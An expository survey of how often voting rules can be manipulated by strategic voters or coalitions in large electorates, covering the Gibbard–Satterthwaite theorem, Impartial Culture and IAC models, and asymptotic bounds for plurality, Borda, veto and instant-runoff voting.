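# How often voting can be manipulated in large electorates

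## Voting rules, strategic votes and the large-electorate limit

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result. A proof from the 1970s shows that essentially every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards it. The proof does not establish how often the opportunity arises or how many voters have to take part. Both questions have fairly precise answers for elections with many voters and few candidates.

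*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives about the smallest possible example of a strategic vote. Three voters choose among A, B and C by plurality, so each ballot gives one point to its top candidate and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Voter 1 puts A first, voter 2 puts B first, and voter 3 truly prefers C to B and B to A. If voter 3 votes honestly, every candidate has one point and the tie-break elects A, voter 3's least preferred candidate. If voter 3 puts B first instead, B wins by two points to one.

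An election has n voters and m alternatives (the candidates, in a political election). Each voter ranks all m alternatives from best to worst, which allows m! different rankings, or six when m = 3. The full list of the voters' rankings is a profile, and a voting rule assigns one winner to every profile. A ballot is sincere if it states the voter's true ranking. Manipulation is casting an insincere ballot that changes the winner to one the voter truly prefers, and a profile is manipulable under a given rule if some voter has such a ballot. Here, as in Conitzer and Walsh, "manipulation" is a technical term that implies no moral judgment. Conitzer and Walsh do list reasons to dislike the practice, however: well-informed voters get more out of their ballots than others do, and a widely liked candidate can lose merely because everyone expects that candidate to lose.

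Groups of voters can manipulate too. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calls a profile coalitionally manipulable if some voters who all prefer another candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. The definition leaves out counter-moves by the voters who stand to lose and the difficulty of organising the coalition, so it measures the opportunity for manipulation and probably overstates how often manipulation would happen.

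### Seven voting rules

McCune and Wilson's *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) uses a 19-voter election that is useful for comparing rules. Six voters rank A over B over C, eight rank B over C over A, four rank C over A over B, and one ranks C over B over A.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Winner here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | B, with 8 (A has 6, C has 5) |
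| Borda | m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0; most points | B, with 23 (C has 18, A has 16) |
| Veto | Fewest last places | B, with 4 (C has 6, A has 9) |
| Two-round (plurality with runoff) | The two alternatives with the most first places meet in a majority vote | A beats B, 10 to 9 |
| Instant-runoff (IRV, also called STV) | The alternative with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice; repeat until one remains | C drops out, then A beats B, 10 to 9 |
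| Maximin | Every pair meets head to head; an alternative's score is its support in its weakest contest; highest score | B, with 9 (A has 6, C has 5) |
| Copeland | One point for each head-to-head win, a fixed fraction of a point for each draw; most points | Three-way tie, one win each |

The Copeland tie arises because A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6. This profile therefore has no Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other. All seven rules are generalized scoring rules, a large family that later theorems cover together.

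In the same profile, A wins under instant-runoff voting, which is the worst outcome for the eight voters who rank B over C over A. If two of them form a coalition and rank C first, A and B have six first places each and C has seven, so A and B tie for elimination. If B is eliminated, C beats A by 13 to 6. If A is eliminated, B beats C by 12 to 7. Both manipulators prefer either result to A winning. If only one of them switched, A and C would tie for elimination with six first places each. With an alphabetical tie-break, C would be eliminated and A would still win. No other voter can get a better result alone, so with that tie-break the minimum coalition size for this profile, meaning the fewest voters who could manipulate it, is two.

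### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved this, confirming an existing conjecture. Mark Satterthwaite found the result independently in his doctoral thesis but, according to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, could not publish it in that form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. Satterthwaite's *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975) connects the result to Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about combining rankings.

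The theorem concerns any rule that always returns exactly one winner, with m ≥ 3 alternatives and no restriction on the rankings voters may hold. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose top choice wins in every profile.
- It is imposing: at least one alternative wins in no profile at all.
- It is manipulable: in at least one profile, at least one voter can gain by an untrue ballot.

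Hardly anyone would accept a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so any rule likely to be accepted can be manipulated if the theorem's conditions hold. With only two alternatives, though, simple majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Choosing the median voter's favourite is also immune if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives lie on a line, say from left to right, and every voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Adding chance to the rule helps only a little. Conitzer and Walsh cite a later theorem of Gibbard's under which the only immune random rules are lotteries over rules in which a single voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two alternatives can ever win.

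The third property requires only one profile in which a voter can manipulate the rule. Nineteen voters with three alternatives can produce 6¹⁹ profiles, about 600 trillion, and a rule that one voter could manipulate in exactly one of them would be as manipulable, in the theorem's sense, as a rule open to manipulation in half of them. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a rule that can rarely be manipulated from one that can be manipulated at every election. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, point out that there is no absolute answer to which rules are least manipulable, since it depends on how voters behave and how one measures manipulability.

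### Frequency, and the models behind it

The usual measure is the frequency of manipulability, which is the probability that one voter, or a coalition of a stated size, can manipulate a profile drawn at random. The standard setting fixes the number of alternatives, m, and lets the number of voters, n, grow without limit. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) showed that the number of votes needed is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. Xia judged that results for fixed m and large n suit political elections best, because these have few alternatives and many voters. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024), which sorted the elections that researchers simulate by size, likewise put political ones at 2 to 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters.

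Researchers also study the large-electorate limit partly because it is easier to handle mathematically than any particular n, as Durand (2025) acknowledges in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. The limit alone does not show how many voters are enough for it to be a good approximation. A committee ranking hundreds of grant applications would need the opposite limit, with many alternatives, which Dey and Narahari (2013) studied in *Asymptotic Collusion-Proofness of Voting Rules*.

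Drawing votes "at random" requires a distribution, and two have been the most widely used. Under Impartial Culture (IC), each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability. For three candidates, McCune and Wilson describe this as every voter rolling a six-sided die. Boehmer and colleagues trace the first use of IC to a 1952 work by Guilbaud on cycles like the one above. Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC), which dates from the 1970s, makes every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking equally likely.

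IC and IAC can behave very differently. Nineteen voters and six rankings allow 42,504 tallies, so under IAC the tally in McCune and Wilson's example has probability 1 in 42,504. Under IC its probability is only about 1 in 3.5 million, because two of the six rankings have no supporters and independent random choices make balanced tallies more likely. As n grows, the share of each ranking approaches 1/m! under IC, but under IAC the shares stay spread over every possible combination. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019) notes that finding the limiting probability of an event under IAC therefore comes down to computing the volume of the part of the space of shares in which the event occurs.

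The results depend on the choice of model. McCune and Wilson found that in large three-candidate elections, IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score 1.78% of the time under IAC and 2.81% under IC. Boehmer and colleagues remark that the two models are very similar unless there are very few candidates. This is because the rankings' random shares under IAC average out as the number of candidates grows. In a very large IAC electorate, a given candidate's share of first places has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points with three candidates, but about 0.16 points with eight, when there are 40,320 possible rankings.

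Neither model resembles a real electorate. Boehmer and colleagues write that IC is commonly agreed to be unrealistic, yet they found it in 54.6% of the papers with simulated or real ranked ballots, and 16.2% used only IC. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) places elections of similar structure close together on a plane, and those from IC cover only a small area of it. More tellingly, the probability that no Condorcet winner exists tends to a positive limit under IC, while Durand's 2026 paper points to real data in which one almost always exists. IAC at least allows lopsided electorates, but like IC it has no ideological structure, such as a left-right divide.

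Researchers keep using IC partly because it has no parameters to tune, so every study that uses it draws on the same distribution and the results are comparable. McCune and Wilson give a better reason: IC makes elections extremely close, so odd outcomes are relatively likely and it works as something like a worst case. Being hard to manipulate under IC is therefore a fairly demanding test, and a rule that fails it may still do well in practice.

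### Orders of growth

Results about large n usually give a rate and drop the constants. The notation compares one quantity with another as n grows, here with √n:

| Notation | Meaning | Quantities that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| O(√n) | At most a constant times √n, once n is large | 5√n; also the constant 40 |
| o(√n) | Its ratio to √n falls to zero | n^0.4; log n |
| Θ(√n) | Between two positive constant multiples of √n | 3√n + 200 |
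| Ω(√n) | At least a positive constant times √n | √n / 10; also n |
| ω(√n) | Its ratio to √n grows without limit | n / 1,000 |

For a random quantity like the minimum coalition size, a statement such as Θ(√n) means that, for any small ε, there are two constants such that the quantity lies between those multiples of √n with probability at least 1 − ε for all large n.

Dropping the constants can be misleading for real electorates. A coalition of 100√n voters is of lower order than one of n/1,000 voters, but with 1,000,000 voters the first has 100,000 members and the second has 1,000. The first is smaller only when n exceeds 10 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

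### Where the square root comes from

Suppose n voters, with n even, each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. If a vote for one candidate counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, the gap between the candidates is the absolute value of the sum. Each vote has mean 0 and variance 1, and the votes are independent, so the sum has variance n and standard deviation √n. For large n the sum closely follows a bell curve, and the average distance of a bell curve from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The average gap is therefore about 0.8√n votes.

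An exact tie requires n/2 votes on each side, which happens in n!/((n/2)!)² of the 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes. Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn)·(n/e)ⁿ, gives a tie probability of about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 0.8/√n. The approximation is good even for small electorates. With ten voters, the exact probability is 252/1,024, or 24.6%, and the formula gives 25.2%.

| Voters | Average gap | Gap as a share of all votes | Probability of an exact tie |
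|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 votes | 0.8% | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 votes | 0.08% | 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250 |

Each voter who switches sides changes the gap by two votes, so closing the average gap takes about 40 switchers among 10,000 voters and about 400, only ten times as many, among a million.

Elections under IC with more alternatives work the same way. With three alternatives, each ballot changes the difference between two plurality scores by +1, −1 or 0, each with probability one third. The standard deviation of this difference is therefore about 0.82√n, compared with about 1.41√n for Borda scores. A single voter can matter only when such a difference is within a vote or two of zero, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A coalition whose size is a fixed multiple of √n is on the same scale as the differences.

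This depends on the coins being fair. If each voter favours the first candidate with probability 51%, then among a million voters the expected lead is 20,000 votes, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the probability of a tie is around 10⁻⁹⁰. The expected lead grows in proportion to n, so the random variation, which is still of order √n, becomes negligible by comparison.

Real elections look much more like this than like fair coins. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, calculate that if a million voters tossed fair coins, the margin would have a standard deviation of a tenth of a percentage point. Large elections are typically decided by far more. Of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, they count about 500 that ended within 1,000 votes and none that tied. Some elections are closer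 than coin-tossing would suggest. In *Ties, damned ties, and statistics*, the Princeton Election Consortium calculates that if 2 million people tossed coins, each candidate's total would have a standard deviation of 707 votes. The margins reported at the time between Al Franken and Norm Coleman, who were competing for a Minnesota seat in the US Senate, were much smaller than coin-tossing would typically produce.

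Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) rejected the coin-toss model in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, using US and European election results. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. IAC happens to match that rate, because it makes all n + 1 possible tallies for two candidates and n voters equally likely, so for even n a tie has probability 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 voters that is 1 in 10,001, compared with 1 in 125 under IC.

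## The chance that one voter can manipulate (1973–2006)

A voter can manipulate a near-tie between the leaders only if they prefer the runner-up to the leader and have a ballot that helps the runner-up more than their sincere one does. Soon after Gibbard published his theorem, the economist Prasanta Pattanaik took up the question of how often this happens. In a 1975 article, which Dey and Narahari quote, he conjectured that a lone voter has less scope to gain from an untrue ballot as the electorate grows. He explained his interest in a 1978 book, writing that if such voting is unlikely enough, "one need not be unduly worried" that it is possible. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, quotes that passage and finds the same intuition in Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that a single voter has very little influence in a large one-stage election, and in Hegel, who made a similar remark in 1821.

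Whether it is enough for manipulation to be rare depends on what is wrong with it. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, cite the political scientist William Riker, who objected that strategic voting lets the outcome reflect the skill or luck of a few manipulators. Borda answered a similar complaint by saying that his scheme was "intended only for honest men". Baharad and Neeman argue that if working out a useful lie takes even a little effort, voters in a large group will not bother, so the rule will work for dishonest voters too. They also assume that voters know how everyone else will vote. Real voters rarely do, which makes successful lies even rarer. Xia is more concerned, because even a small probability can be too large if a manipulated election does enough harm, so it matters how small the probability is.

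### The first limit theorems

Pazner and Wesley's working paper *A Limit Theorem on the Cheatproofness of the Plurality Rule* (December 1974) gave an answer for plurality before the conjecture appeared in print. Their second paper, *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies* (1975), became a journal article in 1978. By Xia's account, the article proves that under IC the probability that one voter can manipulate plurality tends to zero as n grows. Pazner and Wesley also noted that the result extends to coalitions of n^α voters, for any fixed α below 1/2.

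Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, covered more voting rules and more kinds of electorate. His theorem applies to "representable" systems, in which each ballot gives every alternative some number of points and the highest total wins. These include all positional scoring rules. Voters still draw their rankings independently from one common distribution, but it can be any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, so the electorate may lean heavily towards one candidate. A footnote extends the result to any coalition of o(√n) voters.

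Neither result gave a rate. Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, Borda and a scheme in which voters assign points freely, and found that the frequency of manipulability falls with n once n is large enough. Fristrup and Keiding (1989), in *Asymptotical Strategy-Proofness of Scoring Methods*, then obtained a rate of n^(−1/2), counting as failures both the profiles that someone can manipulate and those that leave the winner undefined because of a tie. Their discussion paper gives this rate for scoring rules in general, but Xia's survey credits the published version, which needed an erratum, only with the result for plurality.

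### The near-tie argument

Nearly all of these results rest on the same argument. It is easiest to follow for a scoring rule with whole-number points, where a top place earns w points and a bottom place earns none.

1. Replacing one ballot changes any alternative's total by at most w, so it changes the gap between two alternatives by at most 2w.
2. Suppose the replacement changes the winner from W to Y. W was level with Y or ahead before the change, and level or behind afterwards. The sincere gap was therefore somewhere between 0 and 2w.
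3. The gap is a sum of n independent terms, one for each ballot. Under IC the terms have mean zero, so the gap has a standard deviation of σ√n for some constant σ. The probability of any one value is then at most about 1/(σ√(2πn)), the height of the bell curve at its centre.
4. There are 2w + 1 such values and m(m − 1) ways of choosing W and Y. Neither number depends on n, so the total probability is at most a constant divided by √n.

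The same argument covers Peleg's lopsided electorates. If two alternatives have the same expected score, the third step applies unchanged. If they do not, the expected gap is much larger than the random variation, as with the 51% coin, and the probability of a near-tie shrinks exponentially. The claim in his footnote also follows, because k voters can close a gap of at most 2wk. Their chance of manipulating the result is therefore at most of order k/√n, which vanishes whenever k is o(√n).

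The two-round rule and IRV need a slightly longer argument, because one ballot can matter at any elimination. But the number of comparisons that decide the winner does not grow with the number of voters, and one of them must be close for a single voter to manipulate the result.

The fourth step depends on keeping m, the number of alternatives, fixed. Dey and Narahari found that when m grows without bound instead, almost every rule they studied remains manipulable with a probability that does not approach zero.

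The argument also requires that one ballot matter only when some totals are nearly equal. Baharad and Neeman constructed a rule that violates this condition. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it elects A if the number of voters who rank A first is even, and B if it is odd. When there is no Condorcet winner and A is about to win, a voter who prefers B to A can elect B by moving A to the top of the ballot. Under IC, the share of profiles with no Condorcet winner approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows, and a single voter can manipulate in essentially all of them. Nobody would adopt such a rule, but it shows that a large electorate does not by itself make manipulation unlikely. Baharad and Neeman found that the 1/√n rate does hold for Copeland, and for a rule that picks at random from the top cycle (roughly, the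 smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it), because a few voters can almost never reverse a majority.

### Plurality with three candidates

The constant is not hard to work out for plurality under IC with candidates A, B and C, when ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. If W wins, voters who rank W first have nothing to gain. A voter who ranks X first cannot help X any further, so the only useful lie is to vote for the remaining candidate, Y, and only voters who rank X over Y over W want to do that. The switch gives Y one more vote and leaves W's total unchanged, so it elects Y only if Y was tied with W and ties favour W, or if Y was one vote behind and ties favour Y. For the pair A and B, this means that A's votes minus B's must equal 0 or −1, and C must not be ahead of them.

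That difference has the standard deviation of about 0.82√n worked out earlier, or exactly √(2n/3). A local limit theorem, which estimates the probability of a single value of a sum, puts the probability of each value near zero at about √(3/(4πn)), or 0.489/√n. The two values together have probability 0.977/√n. C trails in about half of these cases, because C's total is as likely to fall below n/3 as above it and, for large n, is independent of the difference between A and B. That leaves 0.489/√n for this pair. The other two pairs contribute the same amount:

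3·√(3/(4πn)) ≈ 1.47/√n

The calculation leaves out cases in which all three candidates are nearly tied, which have probability of order 1/n, and cases in which no voter has the required ranking, whose probability falls exponentially as n grows.

The probability that at least one voter can manipulate is therefore about 1.47% (1 in 68) with 10,000 voters and about 0.147% (1 in 680) with 1,000,000. When the opportunity exists, about a sixth of the electorate has it, since any voter with the ranking X over Y over W could act alone. A given voter's chance is thus about a sixth as large, or 1 in 410 with 10,000 voters and 1 in 4,100 with 1,000,000. Baharad and Neeman's argument about the effort of lying depends on a given voter's chance.

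The same calculation for Borda gives a smaller constant. When A leads B, a voter who ranks C over B over A can raise B by one point, and a voter who ranks B over A over C can lower A by one point. A voter who ranks B over C over A already gives B the largest possible advantage over A. So a single voter can close a gap of only one point, as under plurality, but Borda gaps vary more, with a variance of 2n. The result is about 0.85/√n. This fits Nitzan's finding that Borda was more sensitive than plurality to changes in preferences at every size of electorate, but more open to manipulation by individuals only when the number of voters was small enough.

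Baharad and Neeman put the manipulable proportion for Borda with three alternatives at 16.5% for n = 10, 10.1% for n = 30 and 7.9% for n = 50. At n = 10, their figure rises to 19.9% with four alternatives and 21.5% with five. Their calculation counts near-ties between one given pair of alternatives, whether or not either is in the lead. With three alternatives and 50 voters, counting near-ties in all three pairs, but only when the close pair leads, gives roughly 12%. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that manipulation is a second-order concern even in fairly small groups.

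### Slinko's bounds

Between 1999 and 2006 the mathematician Arkadii Slinko studied how often one voter can manipulate the familiar voting rules. In *The Majoritarian Compromise is Asymptotically Strategy-Proof* (1999), he obtained O(1/√n) for a rule that counts first choices, then first and second choices, and so on, until some alternative has a majority. He extended this rate to the classical rules in *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (2000). In *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (2002), he proved an upper bound of K/√n for plurality and the two-round rule, where K does not depend on n. He also proved a lower bound of the same form for plurality, with a different constant. The frequency for plurality is therefore Θ(1/√n), which agrees with the local limit estimate.

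Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* (2004) bounds how often coalitions can manipulate what he calls faithful scoring rules, in which each place on the ballot earns strictly more points than the next. Borda is faithful, but plurality is not, because second and third place both earn nothing. For each faithful rule, k voters can manipulate at most a proportion Dk/√n of profiles under IC, where the constant D depends on m but not on n or k. The same bound applies to the proportion of profiles in which k voters could change the winner, whether or not they would prefer the result.

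The proof uses a counting argument instead of the bell curve. Take two alternatives, a and b, and remove a from every ballot. There are mⁿ ways to put it back, since a can go in any of m places on each ballot. If one way places a at least as high as another does on every ballot, and strictly higher on some, then under a faithful rule a scores strictly more in the first and b cannot score more, so the gap between a and b must differ. No two ways that produce the same gap can therefore be compared in this sense. Such a collection is called an antichain, and a 1969 theorem of Ian Anderson's implies that it can contain at most a proportion C/√n of the mⁿ possibilities. With m = 2, the size of the largest antichain is the number of ways to split n voters evenly, the same count that gives the tie probability for coin-tossing voters.

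Each possible gap occurs in at most C/√n of all profiles. A group of k voters can affect the result only when some gap is at most 2k times the top score. The number of relevant gaps therefore grows in proportion to k, so the group can affect the result in at most Dk/√n of all profiles.

For a coalition of order n^α, the bound is of order 1/n^(1/2 − α), which goes to zero for every α below 1/2, but very slowly when α is close to 1/2. With α = 0.4, the coalition has about 40 members among 10,000 voters and 251 among a million, and the factor k/√n falls only from 0.40 to 0.25. Reducing this factor tenfold requires 10 billion times as many voters.

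### Voters who are not independent

All the bounds under IC assume that voters draw their rankings independently. Baharad and Neeman relaxed this assumption by placing the voters in a sequence and allowing nearby voters' rankings to be correlated. Each individual voter must still be equally likely to hold any ranking. The sequence must also be ergodic, which here means roughly that long-run averages are the same in every electorate drawn. Finally, the dependence between two voters' rankings must fade quickly enough with distance for the correlations to have a finite sum.

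A central limit theorem for dependent variables then applies. The gap between two alternatives still has a standard deviation of σ√n, but σ² is now the variance of one voter's contribution plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later voters' contributions. The rest of the argument is unchanged. One of their examples is a sequence of numbers with variance 4/3 whose covariance halves at each step. Its σ² is 4, three times the value under independence. Agreement among neighbours spreads the totals out, so near-ties are about 0.58 times as likely.

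Baharad and Neeman show that the large-electorate result does not depend on strict independence between voters, a condition no real town satisfies. Their result does not fully generalise Peleg's, because he allowed a lopsided electorate and they require every ranking to be equally likely. Their rate of 1/√n is also less well supported than their limit. A central limit theorem is enough to show that the probability of a near-tie goes to zero, but the rate assumes that the bell curve is accurate at the scale of a few points, which needs a sharper theorem.

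Correlation that does not fade with distance changes the rate. Baharad and Neeman describe IAC with an urn containing one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, takes its ranking, and returns it with α extra balls of the same colour. IC is the case α = 0 and IAC the case α = 1. The sequence is not ergodic when α is positive, because the long-run shares of the colours are random. Baharad and Neeman suspected that it is ergodic for every α but could not verify this. The first voter is as strongly correlated with the thousandth as with the second, so gaps are typically of order n and near-ties are much rarer. Slinko showed in *On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption* (2002) that for scoring rules and multistage elimination rules, k voters can manipulate less than Ck/n of the possible tallies. He returned to the same rules under IAC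 in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* (2006). For plurality with three candidates, integrating over the possible shares gives a frequency of about 3.1/n for a single voter. That is 1 in 3,300 with 10,000 voters and 1 in 330,000 with a million, compared with 1 in 68 and 1 in 680 under IC.

Other kinds of dependence make manipulation more likely. Suppose the electorate consists of ten equal blocs, each of which draws one ranking at random and votes as a unit. Under plurality with three candidates, the two leaders tie exactly and some voter can exploit the tie in 12% of cases. This figure is the same whether each bloc has ten members or a million, because there are only ten independent draws however large the electorate is.

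A different problem arises when neighbouring voters come in pairs with opposite rankings. Each pair gives every alternative the same number of Borda points, so the totals stay within a few points of each other however large n is. If the pairing starts at a random place in the sequence, this electorate satisfies Baharad and Neeman's stated conditions, but their bound divides by σ, which is zero here.

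### Missing lower bounds

Apart from Slinko's result for plurality, these theorems give only upper bounds. A frequency known to be O(1/√n) might fall like 1/n, or faster. The bounds therefore could not be used to rank the rules, and by 2006 nobody had ruled out that some familiar rule could be manipulated far less often than plurality in large electorates.

Lower bounds are harder for two reasons. First, near-ties must be shown to be common enough, and Xia points out that the usual central limit theorems have an error of order 1/√n, as large as the probability being bounded. Second, some voter must be able to exploit the near-tie. Under plurality this is simple, since a voter whose favourite cannot win can vote for the runner-up. Under IRV, a close contest at an early elimination is useful only if eliminating the other candidate leads to a winner whom some voter prefers, and that same voter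 can change who is eliminated. The estimate of 0.85/√n settles the order for Borda with three candidates, but it does not cover other scoring rules or IRV. Later theorems gave a much weaker lower bound for almost every rule. For integer-valued scoring rules and IRV, the gap remained until Xia proved a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound in 2023.

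## Coalitions of unlimited size and the smallest that succeeds (1985–2010)

Under IC, a large enough group of like-minded voters can almost always change the result of a large election, though a lone voter almost never can. Suppose A wins a plurality election with three candidates. About n/3 voters rank A first, while about n/2 prefer B to A, because each voter is equally likely to prefer either one. If everyone who prefers B to A votes for B, B gets about n/2 votes, A still has about n/3, and C keeps the remaining n/6. B wins, which every member of the coalition prefers. The coalition fails only if random variation, which is of order √n, cancels the expected margin of n/6. With 1,000 voters, the probability of that is below one in ten million. Manipulation is easier with more candidates, because with m candidates the winner's share falls to about 1/m, while about half the electorate still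 prefers any given rival to the winner.

### Kim and Roush's theorem

Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that, under IC, the probability that some coalition can manipulate tends to 1 for every positional scoring rule except veto. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* (2006), give a short proof and show that the convergence is exponentially fast. Suppose W wins and S comes second. The coalition consists of voters who rank W last and S second from last. Each of them moves S to the top and leaves the other candidates in the same order. S gains a fixed number of points per ballot, W still gets nothing from these ballots, and nobody else gains. Closing the gap takes some multiple of √n such voters, and there are more than enough of them when n is large, because their number grows in proportion to n.

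Under veto this move achieves nothing, because second from last already earns a full point. With three candidates and A ahead of B, only voters who rank B over A over C can help B, and they can do so only by vetoing A instead of C. Each switch moves one veto from C to A, so B can match or beat both only if B has at most n/3 vetoes, the average. A runner-up among three is as likely to be above the average as below it, so the limit is 1/2. The limit rises toward 1 as m grows.

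Durand notes in a 2025 paper that Kim and Roush's results also cover Maximin and Coombs, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, but not the two-round rule or IRV. These two exceptions are identical when there are only three candidates.

### Why instant-runoff voting resists

Suppose A wins under IRV with three candidates. If a majority prefers some rival to A, that majority can elect the rival by ranking it first. So A is safe from manipulation only if A is the Condorcet winner. If A is, a coalition can succeed only by getting A eliminated in the first round. Its members already rank someone else first, so they cannot reduce A's first-place votes. If more than a third of voters rank A first, A cannot come last in the first round and then beats whoever is left.

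If A has fewer than n/3 votes, a coalition can almost always succeed in a large IC electorate. Some of its members vote for the third candidate, so that both of A's rivals pass A and the coalition's favourite wins the final. A coalition backing one rival could fail if too many of A's supporters rank the other rival second, but a coalition backing that other rival would then succeed.

The limiting probability that a three-candidate IRV election is safe is therefore the probability that some candidate beats both rivals and has more than a third of the first places. For a given candidate, each of these three conditions holds when a sum of n independent terms exceeds its mean. For large n the sums are approximately jointly normal, with correlations 1/√2, 1/√2 and 1/3, and the probability that all three exceed their means is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(4π), or 0.277. Adding the probabilities for the three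 candidates gives 0.831, so the limiting probability of manipulability is about 16.9%, compared with 100% for plurality and Borda and 50% for veto.

This agrees with the ranking of eight rules for three candidates in Lepelley and Valognes's *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity* (2003). They found that the order of the rules can depend heavily on social homogeneity, the tendency of voters to have similar preferences, but that IRV, which they call the Hare method, was the least manipulable at every level of homogeneity. The 16.9% also depends on an exact balance between the candidates. Durand's 2026 paper shows that the limit for IRV falls to zero if the electorate favours one ranking even slightly.

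### Limits under IAC

Durand observes that Kim and Roush's theorem cannot rank voting rules, because it gives almost all of them the same score of 1. IAC is more useful, since with three candidates the limits under IAC lie strictly between 0 and 1. The shares of voters holding each ranking stay spread out as the electorate grows, so a candidate often leads by a fixed fraction of the electorate, and there may be too few discontented voters to overturn the result.

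The limits are volumes in the space of shares. With three candidates that space is a five-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, because the six shares are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that under plurality the sincere order is A, then B, then C. Write p(ABC) for the share of voters who rank A over B over C. A coalition can elect B when

p(BAC) + p(BCA) + p(CBA) > p(ABC) + p(ACB),

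which says that the voters who prefer B to A outnumber those who rank A first. The condition for electing C is similar. These conditions and the ones that fix the sincere order are all linear inequalities, so each cuts the simplex along a flat surface, and what remains is a polytope. The manipulable volume is the volume of the polytope for B plus that of the polytope for C, minus their overlap. Dividing by the volume of the simplex, 1/120, and multiplying by 6 for the six possible orders of finish gives the probability.

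Lepelley and Mbih first derived the inequalities for plurality in 1987, and Favardin, Lepelley and Serais analyzed the Borda rule in 2002. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* extends the inequalities to every scoring rule and any number of candidates. It reproduces the known limits for three candidates and adds simulated values for four and five.

| Rule | IC, 3 candidates | IAC, 3 candidates | IAC, 4 candidates (simulated) | IAC, 5 candidates (simulated) |
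|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 29.17% | 87.38% | 99.51% |
| Borda | 100% | 50.25% | 95.65% | 99.76% |
| Veto | 50% | 51.85% | 87.13% | 97.15% |

With three candidates under plurality, a coalition could elect B in 24.65% of cases, C in 15.63%, and either one in about 11%. Under veto, no coalition can elect the candidate who came last. Its members already veto other candidates, so they can only move their vetoes among those candidates, who cannot all end up with more vetoes than the last-placed candidate.

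The exact calculation becomes very hard with four candidates, where the simplex has 23 dimensions, and existing algorithms cannot handle the 119 dimensions that five candidates require. The simulations instead sampled random points, 8 million for four candidates and 800,000 for five. With four candidates, this is not precise enough to distinguish the figures for plurality and veto, because only about one sampled point in 24 has the assumed order of finish. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.16 percentage points, and the two differ by 0.25. Other researchers have computed the exact value for plurality, which is 87.28%.

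The rise towards 100% is much larger than any sampling error. It occurs because IAC and IC electorates become more similar as candidates are added, so IAC separates the rules well only when there are very few candidates.

The three-candidate limits are good approximations for small electorates under IAC. Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, in *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2010), computed exact figures for 32 voters: 29.5% for plurality, 47.5% for Borda and 49.9% for veto. Under IC, the figures for 32 voters are further from their limits, at 76.8%, 86.6% and 45.0%. Copeland is much more resistant in both models, at 9.0% under IAC and 24.7% under IC. This is partly because they break ties at random, so no one can gain by lying when there is a three-way Copeland tie. With an odd number of voters and three candidates, their version of Copeland is never manipulable.

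### How many voters it takes

For most scoring rules under IC, one voter can almost never manipulate, while an unlimited coalition almost always can. Neither result is much help in judging how hard manipulation would be in practice, because someone has to find the members, persuade them and tell them how to vote. If every pair of members has to negotiate in secret, the effort grows with the square of the coalition's size.

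The minimum coalition size is more informative. It counts as infinite if no coalition can manipulate the profile. Reyhani and colleagues credit the idea of studying this size to John Chamberlin, who estimated its average by simulation in 1985. Suppose A wins under plurality with x first places, B has y, and z voters prefer B to A without ranking B first. Only those z voters can help B. They can succeed if y + z is at least x, and x − y of them are needed to tie. Under IC, y + z is about n/2 and x is about n/3, so success is nearly certain, while x − y is only of order √n.

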